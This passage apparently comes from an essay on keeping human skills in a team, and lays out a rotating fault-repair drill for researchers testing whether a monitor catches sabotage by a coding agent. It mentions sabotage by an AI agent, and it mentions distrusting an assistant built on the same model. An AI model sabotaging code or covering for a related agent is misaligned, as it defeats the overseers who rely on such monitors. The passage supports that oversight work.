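A team can fix much of this by counting practice as work. The manager schedules it, lowers other targets to account for the hours it takes, and keeps practice scores out of performance reviews. People should still see their own scores, and the team needs to know whether enough of its members can do the job.

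### A procedure for a team of five

Suppose the researcher and four colleagues are testing whether a monitor catches sabotage by a coding agent. Their assistant runs on the same model as that agent, so they don't want to depend on it to debug the experiment. They also rent computers for two weeks at a time, so they need to fix faults quickly.

1. **Write down what the team must be able to do.** Theirs is: "On at least 90% of working days, someone here can find and repair a typical fault within an hour, without AI."
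2. **Test everyone once.** A colleague from another team plants four faults, and each member tries to repair them alone. Three people fix 8 of 12 between them, and the other two fix 1 of 8.
3. **Work out how many people the team needs.** If each person is available with probability a and repairs a typical fault in time with probability s, the chance that at least one of n people succeeds is 1 − (1 − a × s)ⁿ.
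4. **Take turns.** The three who did best have one drill a week between them, so each repairs a fault every three weeks. The person who did the last repair plants the next fault.
5. **Explain the repair.** After each drill, the person explains it to a colleague, who asks one question that they couldn't have prepared for.

With a = 0.8 and s = 0.7, the formula gives these results:

| People in practice | Chance that someone can repair the fault |
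|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 96% |

Three people are just enough. The formula is somewhat optimistic because it only holds if people's absences and failures are unrelated. Colleagues go to the same conferences, and a fault that one of them can't handle is more likely to be too hard for the others.

Each drill takes about 20 minutes to plant, up to an hour to repair, and 10 minutes for two people to discuss. Over 48 weeks that adds up to 80 hours, or less than 1% of the team's working time. The three people in the rotation do nearly all of this work, so the manager reduces each person's other work by about 24 hours a year.

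In one drill, a monitor normally misses 42 of 200 sabotaged files, or 21%, but this morning the measured rate is 12%. Nobody has changed the monitor to explain the apparent improvement, so the researcher counts the files and finds that the program scored only 100. She compares the scored files with the full list and sees that every long file is missing. She then checks the code that loads the files and finds that someone has added a length limit. She removes it, and the rate returns to 21%. The repair takes her 35 minutes.

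Her colleague then asks what the program would have reported if the limit had removed the short files instead. She remembers that the monitor missed 30 of the 100 long files, so she answers 30%. Someone who had only found the faulty line by chance might not have been able to answer.

After eight weeks, the three have repaired five of eight faults within the hour, or about 63%. At that rate, the chance that someone can repair a fault falls to about 88%, which is below the target. Eight drills are too few to be sure the rate has dropped, because if it were still 70%, they would fix five or fewer about 45% of the time. But the team has little margin, and one of the three plans to leave in the spring, so it trains a fourth person now. To keep each person's turn at every three weeks, it holds four drills every three weeks, which raises the total drill time to about 107 hours a year.
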